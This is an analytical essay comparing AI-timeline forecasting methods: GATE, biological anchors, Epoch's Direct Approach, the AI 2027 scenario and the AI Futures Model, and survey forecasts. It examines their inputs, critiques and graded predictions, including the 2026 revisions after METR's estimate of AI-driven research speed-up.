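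Epoch AI did not present these numbers as its own forecasts. It called the investment figure unrealistic in its announcement, also titled *GATE* (2025), and its user guide describes the outputs as conditional on the model's assumptions and more reliable as qualitative patterns than as quantities. These caveats are a fair defence of GATE as a way to explore scenarios, but they also mean that it can't yet match a survey or a market at forecasting adoption.

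### Biological anchors and the growth of effective compute

GATE's default for full automation, 10^36.5 FLOP, comes from Cotra's 2020 report on *biological anchors*, the brain-based model that gave a median of about 2050. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec had already compared computers with the brain in 1988 and predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

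Cotra estimated the computation needed to train such a system, not just run one. She used several reference points, including the brain's computing power and, at the extreme, all the computation in animal brains over evolution, about 10^45 FLOP. She combined these into one weighted distribution and estimated when growing budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make training affordable.

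Cotra's compute requirement assumed 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025. The GATE paper does not mention converting between the two. If algorithms improved threefold each year from 2020 to 2025, the same requirement in 2025 units would be about 240 times lower. That would shorten the distance from the largest training run to full automation by more than a fifth on a logarithmic scale.

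Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the forecast, drawing on a report card by John Crox. Crox compared Epoch's data with the inputs to Cotra's model and to Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it, in which AI speeds up AI research.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation for the largest runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
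| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The first figure for Cotra and Davidson follows from the other two. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, 13.5 orders of magnitude short of 10^36.5. Closing that gap takes 24 years if growth is 3.6-fold a year and 13 years if it is 10.7-fold.

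Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold over seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. But later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

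With Epoch's growth rates, Davidson's model gives a median of 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but that doesn't validate the model, since human-level AI has not arrived and current opinion may be wrong. Epoch's figures include companies' plans for the next few years as well as past data.

A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, objects that the hard part is estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander answers that the extreme reference points roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. Neither side can prove its case yet, because forecasters can check the growth rates every year but can't check the computation requirement until human-level AI exists.

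### The Direct Approach with tournament answers

In 2023 Epoch AI published a simpler model, described in its *Direct Approach interactive model*, that has been compared directly with people's forecasts. The model's milestone is *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people deployed it widely.

Epoch's model replaces the brain with a *scaling law*, a formula for how a language model's prediction errors shrink as the model and its training data grow. The smaller the errors, the more text a judge must read to tell the system's writing from a human expert's. Epoch sets the threshold at the training computation for which that text would be about as long as a scientific paper, with a wide range around this length. It also assumes that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge. This figure comes from a poll of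 Epoch's staff, and Epoch calls it perhaps its most subjective. Since developers may find methods that need less computation than imitating human text, Epoch treats the result as a rough upper limit and adjusts it downwards.

In each simulated future, transformative AI arrives in the first year when the effective compute of the largest training run exceeds this requirement. The model caps spending at a small share of world output and also caps algorithmic progress. Unlike GATE, it extends past trends and doesn't feed AI's profits back into investment.

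Hadshar replaced three of Epoch's inputs with answers from the XPT and left the rest unchanged.

| | Epoch | XPT experts | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Median date | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
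| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 74% | 66% |

Epoch's ranges are 80 percent intervals. The others run from the median forecaster's 5th percentile to the 95th, so they should be wider for the same degree of uncertainty, but they are much narrower.

Small differences in yearly growth compound into large ones. Over ten years, the middle of Epoch's range multiplies spending by about 110, and the middle of the superforecasters' range multiplies it by 2.3. The starting cost matters far less, since Epoch's growth rate would raise $35 million to $60 million in little more than a year. The ten-year factors for algorithms are even further apart, at about 20,000 and 28, but the model reduces the rate to allow for the move from image recognition to other tasks, and also imposes the ceiling. Hadshar found that spending growth contributed most to the difference between the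 dates, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

The same pattern appears when the biological anchors model uses superforecasters' answers as inputs. In Hadshar's comparison, the chance that enough computation is affordable by 2050 falls from 46 percent with Cotra's inputs to about 20 percent with the superforecasters'. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* disputes some of Cotra's spending assumptions and calls one of them, a $1 billion training run in 2025, too high.

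### What happened to the inputs

Spending grew much faster than the XPT participants expected. If physical computation for the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year and chips improved at GATE's starting rate of 27.5 percent, the cost of a run grew about 180 percent a year (2.8-fold) through larger budgets and longer runs. This rough estimate is far above both groups' ranges and about twice the top of Epoch's.

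Epoch AI had already raised its range to 146 to 246 percent in October 2023. Its first estimate had used only the largest training runs, while the new one used all significant runs in its database. After this and other revisions, the model's median date for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2029, with a 57 percent chance of arrival by 2030. The choice of which past runs to include can thus change a forecast nearly as much as several years of new evidence.

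Hadshar calculated the participants' growth rates from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so they are averages over 26 years. Rapid growth at first and none later could give a low average. But the superforecasters' upper rate, 11 percent a year, multiplies spending by only 15 over the whole period. Growth of 2.8-fold a year does that in less than three years. Spending would have to fall a long way for their range to be right.

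The threefold estimate for algorithms lies inside Epoch's original range and well above the participants' ranges. But the XPT question was about the computation needed to match AlexNet, the same measure that misled Cotra. The historical trend on that measure was about 1.7-fold a year, at the top of the experts' range. Some participants expected the trend to continue, while others doubted anyone was still working on the problem because OpenAI's public leaderboard for it had received no submissions. The participants may have answered the question sensibly, in which case the error came from using their answers for a different quantity.

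The rate of algorithmic progress is still disputed. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a rate of about 60-fold per year when later developers catch up with results that others have already achieved. The data leave out many commercial systems, and dropping two data points noticeably changes the estimate. The estimate also measures catch-up progress rather than progress at the frontier, so using it unadjusted in the Direct Approach would repeat the AlexNet mistake in the opposite direction.

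Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can score the three dates. But the drivers are evidence against 2052 and 2065 as outputs of this model. They are much weaker evidence about the participants' own views, because the participants didn't believe the model. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75 percent chance of arriving by 2070, whereas the Direct Approach gave 53 percent with the superforecasters' inputs. For experts, the figures were 16 and 65 percent.

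Part of this gap is due to definitions. The survey defined transformative AI as growth in world output of more than 15 percent in one year, so a participant could expect very capable AI but not such fast growth. Participants were also not paid for accuracy. Still, most of the superforecasters' scepticism was about something other than spending and algorithms, perhaps whether more computation would be enough or whether the economy could change so quickly. Their spending forecasts were too low, but correcting those forecasts might not have changed their minds.

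### Why use such models?

Readers can inspect a causal model's assumptions. Crox could identify the number that had caused the error in the 2020 forecast, replace it and rerun the calculation, which no one can do with a survey median. Critics had already found the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist doubted Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster progress and thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for such uncertain quantities.

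Researchers can also use models to answer conditional questions. In GATE, users can simulate a limit on the size of training runs or a tax on hardware and see how the projected date of full automation changes. A prediction market would need a separate contract for every policy, with enough traders in each.

Another advantage of a model is that its forecasts are consistent with each other. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 21 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists. In the later survey, the median chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 was only 13 percent. A stricter definition and a different group of respondents may explain the difference, but neither questionnaire required the answers to fit together. In a model, every output follows from the same spending path, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which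 step is wrong.

But consistent equations can have the wrong structure. Benzell and Fradkin point out that GATE assumes the curve that converts compute into automation, although this is the central question. They also object to using the same value of ρ for every pair of tasks, such as trimming hedges and driving buses. Automating a task may add little. For example, they probably wouldn't produce transcripts of their podcast if people had to type them. They still think a scenario model needs all three of GATE's parts.

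Potlogea and Ho reply that critics object to GATE for opposite reasons. The model leaves out the slow spread of new technology and the need for robots, but also research breakthroughs outside AI and rapid self-improvement in software. These omissions have opposite effects, but they don't necessarily cancel out. Testing GATE with extra frictions is more informative than pointing to omissions on both sides, though every version keeps the same assumed link from compute to automation.

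Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected to the basic approach of biological anchors because he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that progress since 2020 has mostly come from more computation and steady improvements, as Cotra assumed. Judging by current forecasts, Yudkowsky was right that the model's central estimate of 2050 was too late. But its growth rates were a bigger problem than its basic approach.

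Free parameters also let modellers change a forecast they find implausible. GATE allows values of *C*_full from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, and a modeller can usually find a defensible setting that moves the date. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that adding bottlenecks until the growth rate looks reasonable would force the model to produce the desired answer. Modellers can reduce the problem by publishing their ranges before they see the results and by reporting which inputs matter most, but neither step protects against a range that is wrong from the start. Cotra let users change her inputs, yet her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median.

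Finally, modellers have few outcomes to fit their models to. No economy has automated most of its work, so they borrow parameters from older technologies, chess programs or the brain. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* lists calibrating GATE with real-world data as work still to do. The best remedy is to test the models' intermediate steps, as Crox did for growth rates. GATE leaves out all prices, including wages and interest rates, which respond to expectations years ahead and would make the model easier to test.

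### A missing comparison

Crox compared a model's inputs with data, and Hadshar compared its outputs with survey answers. Neither scored a causal model against a survey or a prediction market on the same resolved questions. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that the field lacked resolved forecasts for checking calibration and that influential models lacked independent validation.

Such a test could be run before transformative AI arrives. The Direct Approach simulates spending on the largest training run for each year, and XPT forecasters gave percentiles for the same quantity at the end of 2024. A researcher could score both with the CRPS once there was an agreed figure for the cost. Epoch built the model in 2023, after the tournament closed in October 2022, so a fair test would run the model with only the data available when the forecasters answered.

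## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The biological anchors model and GATE both use estimates of the human brain's computing power to set the threshold for advanced AI. The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates from what AI systems can do now, mostly in programming. It also publishes predictions for dates a few months or years ahead and grades them, so readers can already compare parts of its forecasts with what happened.

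### The scenario and the model behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop over the next few years. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that automates its own programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy and included figures for revenue, computing power and benchmark scores. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for these events, but their median dates were somewhat later because they also gave some probability to much later dates.

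A separate model forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI as productive as a company with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The model started from a METR time horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. One of the two main forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months of working time, and the other, Lifland, thought it would need 10 years.

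In one version of the model, every doubling takes equally long. In the other, growth is *superexponential*, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before, so that *n* doublings take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.9^{n}}{1-0.9} = 45\,(1-0.9^{n}) \text{ months}.$$

At 167 working hours a month, the lower threshold is about 10 doublings away and the higher one about 16. If the doubling time is constant, reaching them takes 45 and 73 months respectively. If each doubling is faster than the last, it takes 29 and 37 months, so an 80-fold disagreement about the threshold changes the date by only eight months. The model then shortened all these times on the assumption that AI would speed up AI research.

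### A physicist's critique

In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model, aimed mainly at its superexponential curve. On that curve, any number of doublings takes at most 45 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite within that period wherever it starts. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

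The critic accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation for a few years, but found the reasons given for choosing it weak. One reason was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if older models waited longer before release, progress since then took more time than the release dates suggest, which implies slower growth. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another reason was the recent speed-up in METR's measurements, which could equally be a one-off gain from a new kind of training. There were only 11 data points, too few to tell which explanation was right. The critic fitted two curves to them about equally well, and by 2030 one reached infinity while the other reached a time horizon of a few months.

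The model's assumptions about AI's effect on research also fit the past poorly. When run backwards, its equation implied that AI progress was already 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had separately estimated the gain from AI tools at 3 to 30 percent.

The forecasters said they preferred a second model, built around RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would match the best humans. The critic read the code and found that it used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of this curve. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those dates, although the dates differed considerably from the curve.

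A widely shared graph of the forecast had a similar problem because it did not come from the model. Lifland plotted real simulation runs alongside it and then agreed that it did not represent them.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He disagreed with some of its reasoning but revised the model and the write-up. For example, a June 2025 version treated the 10 percent shrinkage as uncertain rather than fixed. The objections showed that the model added little evidence to its authors' judgment, but not that their dates were too early.

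### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the AI Futures Model, which replaced the project's old model in December 2025. The new model uses projections of computing power and research staff to calculate how quickly effective compute grows. As AI takes over coding, researchers can run experiments faster. Later, AI also gains *research taste*, the ability to choose and interpret experiments well, so each experiment yields more. These gains feed back into the growth of effective compute.

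The model's first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. More exactly, the AI alone must be as productive as the programmers would be without AI, while using at most 5 percent of the company's computing power. The next milestone is the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which also matches the best human researcher's taste and so makes human AI researchers obsolete.

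No company is likely to face the choice in the first definition. Determining when the milestone was reached would require confidential data and much judgment, so two honest observers might choose dates many months apart.

The old model, with Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one forecast December 2031. The project traced the five-year difference to four changes.

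| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the METR trend | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The old model implicitly assumed that software progress never gets harder, so an AI that doubled research speed would double the rate of progress for good. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. The forecasters say better modelling changed their views more than new data did.

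Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes. When the old model gave a median of December 2028, his own median was 2030, because he expected the model to have faults he had not found. He adjusted the new model's result in the same way, moving his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032.

The forecasts then moved earlier again.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
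|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April shift mainly to new METR measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, so part of the shift came from his judgment rather than from measurements.

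*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) is the source of the August figures. Brendan Halstead, who joined the other two as a forecaster, gave a median of January 2029. The three forecasts differed most at the late end of their ranges. Kokotajlo was 90 percent confident that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while the equivalent date was in 2050 for Halstead and in 2070 for Lifland.

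### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model depends on an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Forecasters make this estimate using an *anchor*, a quantity they can measure today that rises with effective compute. They decide what value the anchor would have when the Automated Coder arrives, and the model calculates when the anchor will reach that value.

The first anchor was the METR time horizon at 80 percent success, but nobody knows how long a horizon to require. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month was enough or 100 years was needed. Those values are about 10 doublings apart, or 41 months at a four-month doubling time. The shape of the curve matters at least as much. When he replaced superexponential growth with a steady exponential and kept his other inputs, the model's date moved from 2029 to 2034.

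He wrote then that he would rather extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, but that nobody had good data on it. By August the project team thought they had enough data to try this.

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus one. If the gain doubles every *d* months, the wait until the Automated Coder is

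$$t = d \,\log_2 \frac{u^{*}-1}{u_0-1},$$

where *u*₀ is today's uplift and *u\** is the uplift when the milestone arrives. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the threshold and five months for the doubling time. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months from August 2026.

| Doubling time of the gain | Wait | Automated Coder |
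|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |

The threshold is as high as 20 because an AI that matches human programmers overall would be far better than people at most coding tasks and worse at a few, so people and AI together would be many times faster than people alone. The full model gives a median of 32, which Kokotajlo lowered to 20 because people can also use AI inefficiently on tasks where it still saves time. A threshold of 32 would add less than four months to the forecast at a five-month doubling time. The AI Futures Project considers this low sensitivity to the threshold the main advantage of uplift over time horizons.

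Today's uplift is a bigger problem because sources differ widely on it, and Kokotajlo's value of 2 is a compromise between them. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. With the other two inputs unchanged, the forecast is September 2027 for an uplift of 4, May 2029 for 1.2 and spring 2030 for 1.04.

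The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore doubled about 3.6 times, or once every two months. Staff were using Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model, when they reported the higher figure. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened his estimate to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

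The two surveys are a weak basis for a growth rate. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. In METR's earlier experiment, open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, but thought it was making them faster.

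Kokotajlo argues that a constant bias wouldn't affect the doubling time. That is true if staff always overstate the gain (uplift minus 1) by the same factor, but not if they overstate the whole uplift by the same factor. If true uplift was 1.2 times lower than reported in both surveys, it would have risen from 1.04 to 3.33. The gain would then have doubled nearly six times instead of 3.6 times, so it would be growing faster than reported.

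The full model starts from the same two estimates but lets the growth rate change. The gain doubles faster as AI approaches the ability to do every coding task, and automated research speeds up the growth of effective compute. Slower growth in computing power or staff has the opposite effect.

The third anchor is the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. The project relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, so

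$$R = R_0 \times 10^{(\mathrm{ECI}-161)/15},$$

where 161 was the index's value in August 2026 and *R*₀ the leading developer's revenue at the time. The index was rising by 15 points a year, which implies tenfold growth in revenue each year. Anthropic's revenue had in fact grown that fast for several years.

The forecasters nevertheless used a current growth rate of five- to sevenfold a year. They expected a slowdown soon, and the formula leaves out much of what determines revenue, such as profit margins and the share of computing power used to serve customers instead of training new models. Even if these factors stayed constant, revenue might not keep rising exponentially with the index. Sevenfold annual growth equals tenfold growth per 18 index points, and fivefold equals tenfold per 21. If an Automated Coder corresponded to 100 times today's revenue, it would arrive in 2 years at tenfold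 annual growth, 2.4 years at sevenfold and 2.9 years at fivefold.

Linking revenue to the index instead of the calendar lets the model account for a slowdown in data-centre construction. But the Automated Coder is a capability milestone, and revenue measures adoption, so a company can earn more without improving its models by signing up customers who were slow to adopt AI. The threshold is also a guess, since no one has seen what a company with an Automated Coder earns.

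### Do the three anchors provide independent evidence?

The forecasters gave uplift the most weight. All three anchors produced similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo described this as basically the same answer reached "independently", which made him somewhat more confident.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All three anchors use the same projections of computing power, staff and automation, so an error in those projections moves all three dates together. The revenue anchor is based on the ECI, which was also used to correct the uplift doubling time, and Anthropic supplied much of the evidence for both anchors. The forecasters chose every threshold, and they already had opinions about when the Automated Coder would arrive. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede that they may have favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland saw the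 results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

Suppose each anchor has a typical error of two years. The average of the three dates would have a typical error of 1.2 years if the errors were independent, but 1.9 years if the correlation between any two errors were 0.8, which is hardly better than using one anchor.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same anchors but reached medians 26 months apart, partly because Lifland made an extra allowance for mistakes and for shortages of training data. Still, if one person's three methods agree closely while two people using those methods do not, some of the agreement probably reflects that person's judgment. A better test would have three separate teams each use one anchor, without seeing the others' answers.

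Kokotajlo also noted that a fourth estimate, based on how closely events were following *AI 2027*, gave a similar date. That estimate isn't independent either, because the same group wrote the scenario using many of the same trends.

### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures how fast events moved compared with the scenario. A *pace* of 1 means a quantity is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as the scenario predicted. For example, the scenario has the leading company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which is a pace of about one third.

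| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027. Revenue did best, and the scenario's figure was closer than survey forecasts of AI companies' combined revenue, which were only about half the true total. Computing power was mostly on schedule, though the authors doubted that anyone had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. From a starting point of 72 percent, the SWE-bench score made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Uplift in AI software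 research was only about 17 percent of the prediction, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large the uplift was when the scenario began. A low pace can therefore result from either a wrong starting estimate or slow progress.

The result also depended on how the authors combined the predictions. Averaging over categories gave between 58 and 66 percent, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the result. This choice is reasonable, but it lowers the headline figure by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

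The pace for METR time horizons depended on which curve served as the prediction. It was 0.66 (well behind schedule) against the misdrawn graph that the critic had questioned, and 1.04 (slightly ahead) against a typical run of the 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

In August the project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. It had dropped its predictions about benchmarks for mid-2025 and computing power for late 2025, and it left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. It also began to grade uplift from public and internal AI systems separately. Dropping the benchmark predictions removed one of the worst results, while the dropped computing-power predictions had mostly been on schedule. The change from 65 percent therefore reflects both new data and a different set of predictions.

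The least accurate forecast in August was for public salience, meaning how much attention people pay to AI. The survey question the authors had chosen to measure it showed no progress. They suspect they picked a poor measure, since AI does seem more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but a grade is less informative if forecasters replace a measure after seeing the result.

Some qualitative predictions also failed. AI 2027 predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which its authors believe has not happened. However, its prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was close to the actual gap on the ECI, which was about seven months.

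The project used the pace to calculate new dates. AI 2027 places the period from full coding automation to superintelligence about 21 to 33 months after its publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, the project's preferred figure in August, the period starts in mid-2027. These dates assume a constant pace. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the 65 percent estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

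A pace differs from a proper score because it contains no probabilities. Suppose two people publish the same scenario, one certain that it will happen and the other giving an 80 percent chance that events will move more slowly. If the pace turns out to be 65 percent, both get the same grade, although the second person was right to expect a delay. *AI 2027* is closer to the second case, since the median forecasts behind it were later than the scenario's dates. A forecaster could also get a higher pace by writing a less ambitious scenario.

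Averaging adds another problem, because a quantity that moves faster than predicted can offset one that moves more slowly. The CRPS would penalise both errors. The pace also doesn't show whether the scenario did better than a rival forecast, such as one that simply continued the trends of early 2025. Its advantage is that it converts dollars, benchmark scores and dates into a single figure that anyone can update as news arrives.

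### The November 2026 revision

A clearer test came less than three months after the August forecasts. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that roughly 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.

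Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three, their model gave a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 a probability below 4 percent. If METR's estimate counts as the outcome, a forecast of 4 percent has a Brier score of 0.92, and the other two forecasters did worse. The outcome is uncertain, however. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only 1.2. Anthropic also redacted most of METR's reasoning about the 80 percent from the public report. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and ruled out extra computing power as the explanation.

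A speed-up of 1.7 is also five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It was reached after 19 months, compared with 24 in the scenario, so progress was about 1.26 times as fast as the scenario's. In August, uplift had been among the quantities furthest behind schedule. The two figures are not quite comparable, because METR's estimate covers all AI progress and is for one company. Even so, the reversal shows how much one new source can change the estimated pace.

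The December 2025 model corrected real mistakes in its predecessor, mostly by predicting that AI would help research less, but this result shows that its forecasts of that help became less accurate. The old equations were still wrong, even though one of their outputs happened to be closer to METR's estimate.

The revision's forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 percent chance of one arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

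They reached the new dates in several ways:

- **Research taste.** Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about the inputs.
- **Uplift.** Extending staff members' own reports exponentially gives mid-2028.
- **Automated tasks.** Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
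- **Filtered simulations.** Keeping only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 gives a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well gives a later date.

The filtered simulations deserve the least trust because they are the few runs in which the model came close to METR's estimate, and they still contain whatever made the model wrong. The project had some possible explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion. The other three forecasts are simpler, but they aren't independent because all depend on recent data from one company or on the same measure of AI progress.

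Other forecasters mostly agreed about the direction of the change. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that if the findings are correct, full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought and approaching faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He warned that some people were overreacting, but thought many of them should have changed their minds earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he noted that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks before METR did.

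Evidence from another company, OpenAI, suggests slower progress. Naam found that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80 percent success in the company's own work grew much more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. This may be because Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, or because faster gains on measurable tests do not fully carry over to ordinary research. If the second explanation is right, the new dates are too early, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to do ordinary research too.

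### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Until August 2026, the project did not make clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed no such slowdown. The project then decided that all its dates would assume progress as fast as technically feasible. Part of the move to earlier dates between April and August may therefore come from a change in what some forecasters were predicting.

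The condition makes late outcomes hard to score. The forecasts would clearly cover an Automated Coder that arrived in 2027. But if it hasn't arrived by 2030 and a government has restricted large training runs in the meantime, the forecasters can fairly say that their condition did not hold. Counting early arrivals and discarding late ones would make early forecasts look better than they are, just as scoring only the milestones that have already arrived does.

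The wording is also open to dispute. A company that delays a training run for a month of safety tests is moving more slowly than is technically feasible, but few people would call that the "substantial deliberate slowdown" that the November forecasts exclude. An outside judge would need a rule set before the outcome was known, such as a minimum length of pause or a minimum cut in computing power.

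As with other conditional forecasts, the forecasters could solve most of this by also giving the chance of a substantial slowdown and the chance of reaching the milestone if a slowdown occurs. Combined with the existing dates, these would give an overall forecast that anyone could score.

The missing numbers matter more than usual because Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. If their forecasts help bring one about, the condition will not be met and the 2027 dates will not be scored.

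## One-year forecasts by survey: the 2025 AI Digest questions and the LEAP panel

The dates in the AI Futures Project's updates come from a handful of people. Two surveys have asked hundreds of people about many of the same quantities, with deadlines soon enough that the forecasts can be checked. AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, ran the first at the end of 2024. Its median respondent forecast most benchmark scores for 2025 fairly well but expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the second, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and some of its forecasts were out of date within months.

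### AI Digest's questions for 2025

AI Digest (2025) collected answers from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, after advertising the survey on Twitter, to its mailing list and through its contacts. After filtering, 421 respondents remained. They could skip any question, and about 100 skipped the one on revenue.

These volunteers were not typical of AI researchers. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, found that 73 percent had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The corresponding date from the researchers surveyed in 2023 was 2047, but their question also covered physical tasks. Three-quarters of the volunteers gave more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad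 outcome, such as human extinction.

The group forecast in the table is the median of the respondents' own medians.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
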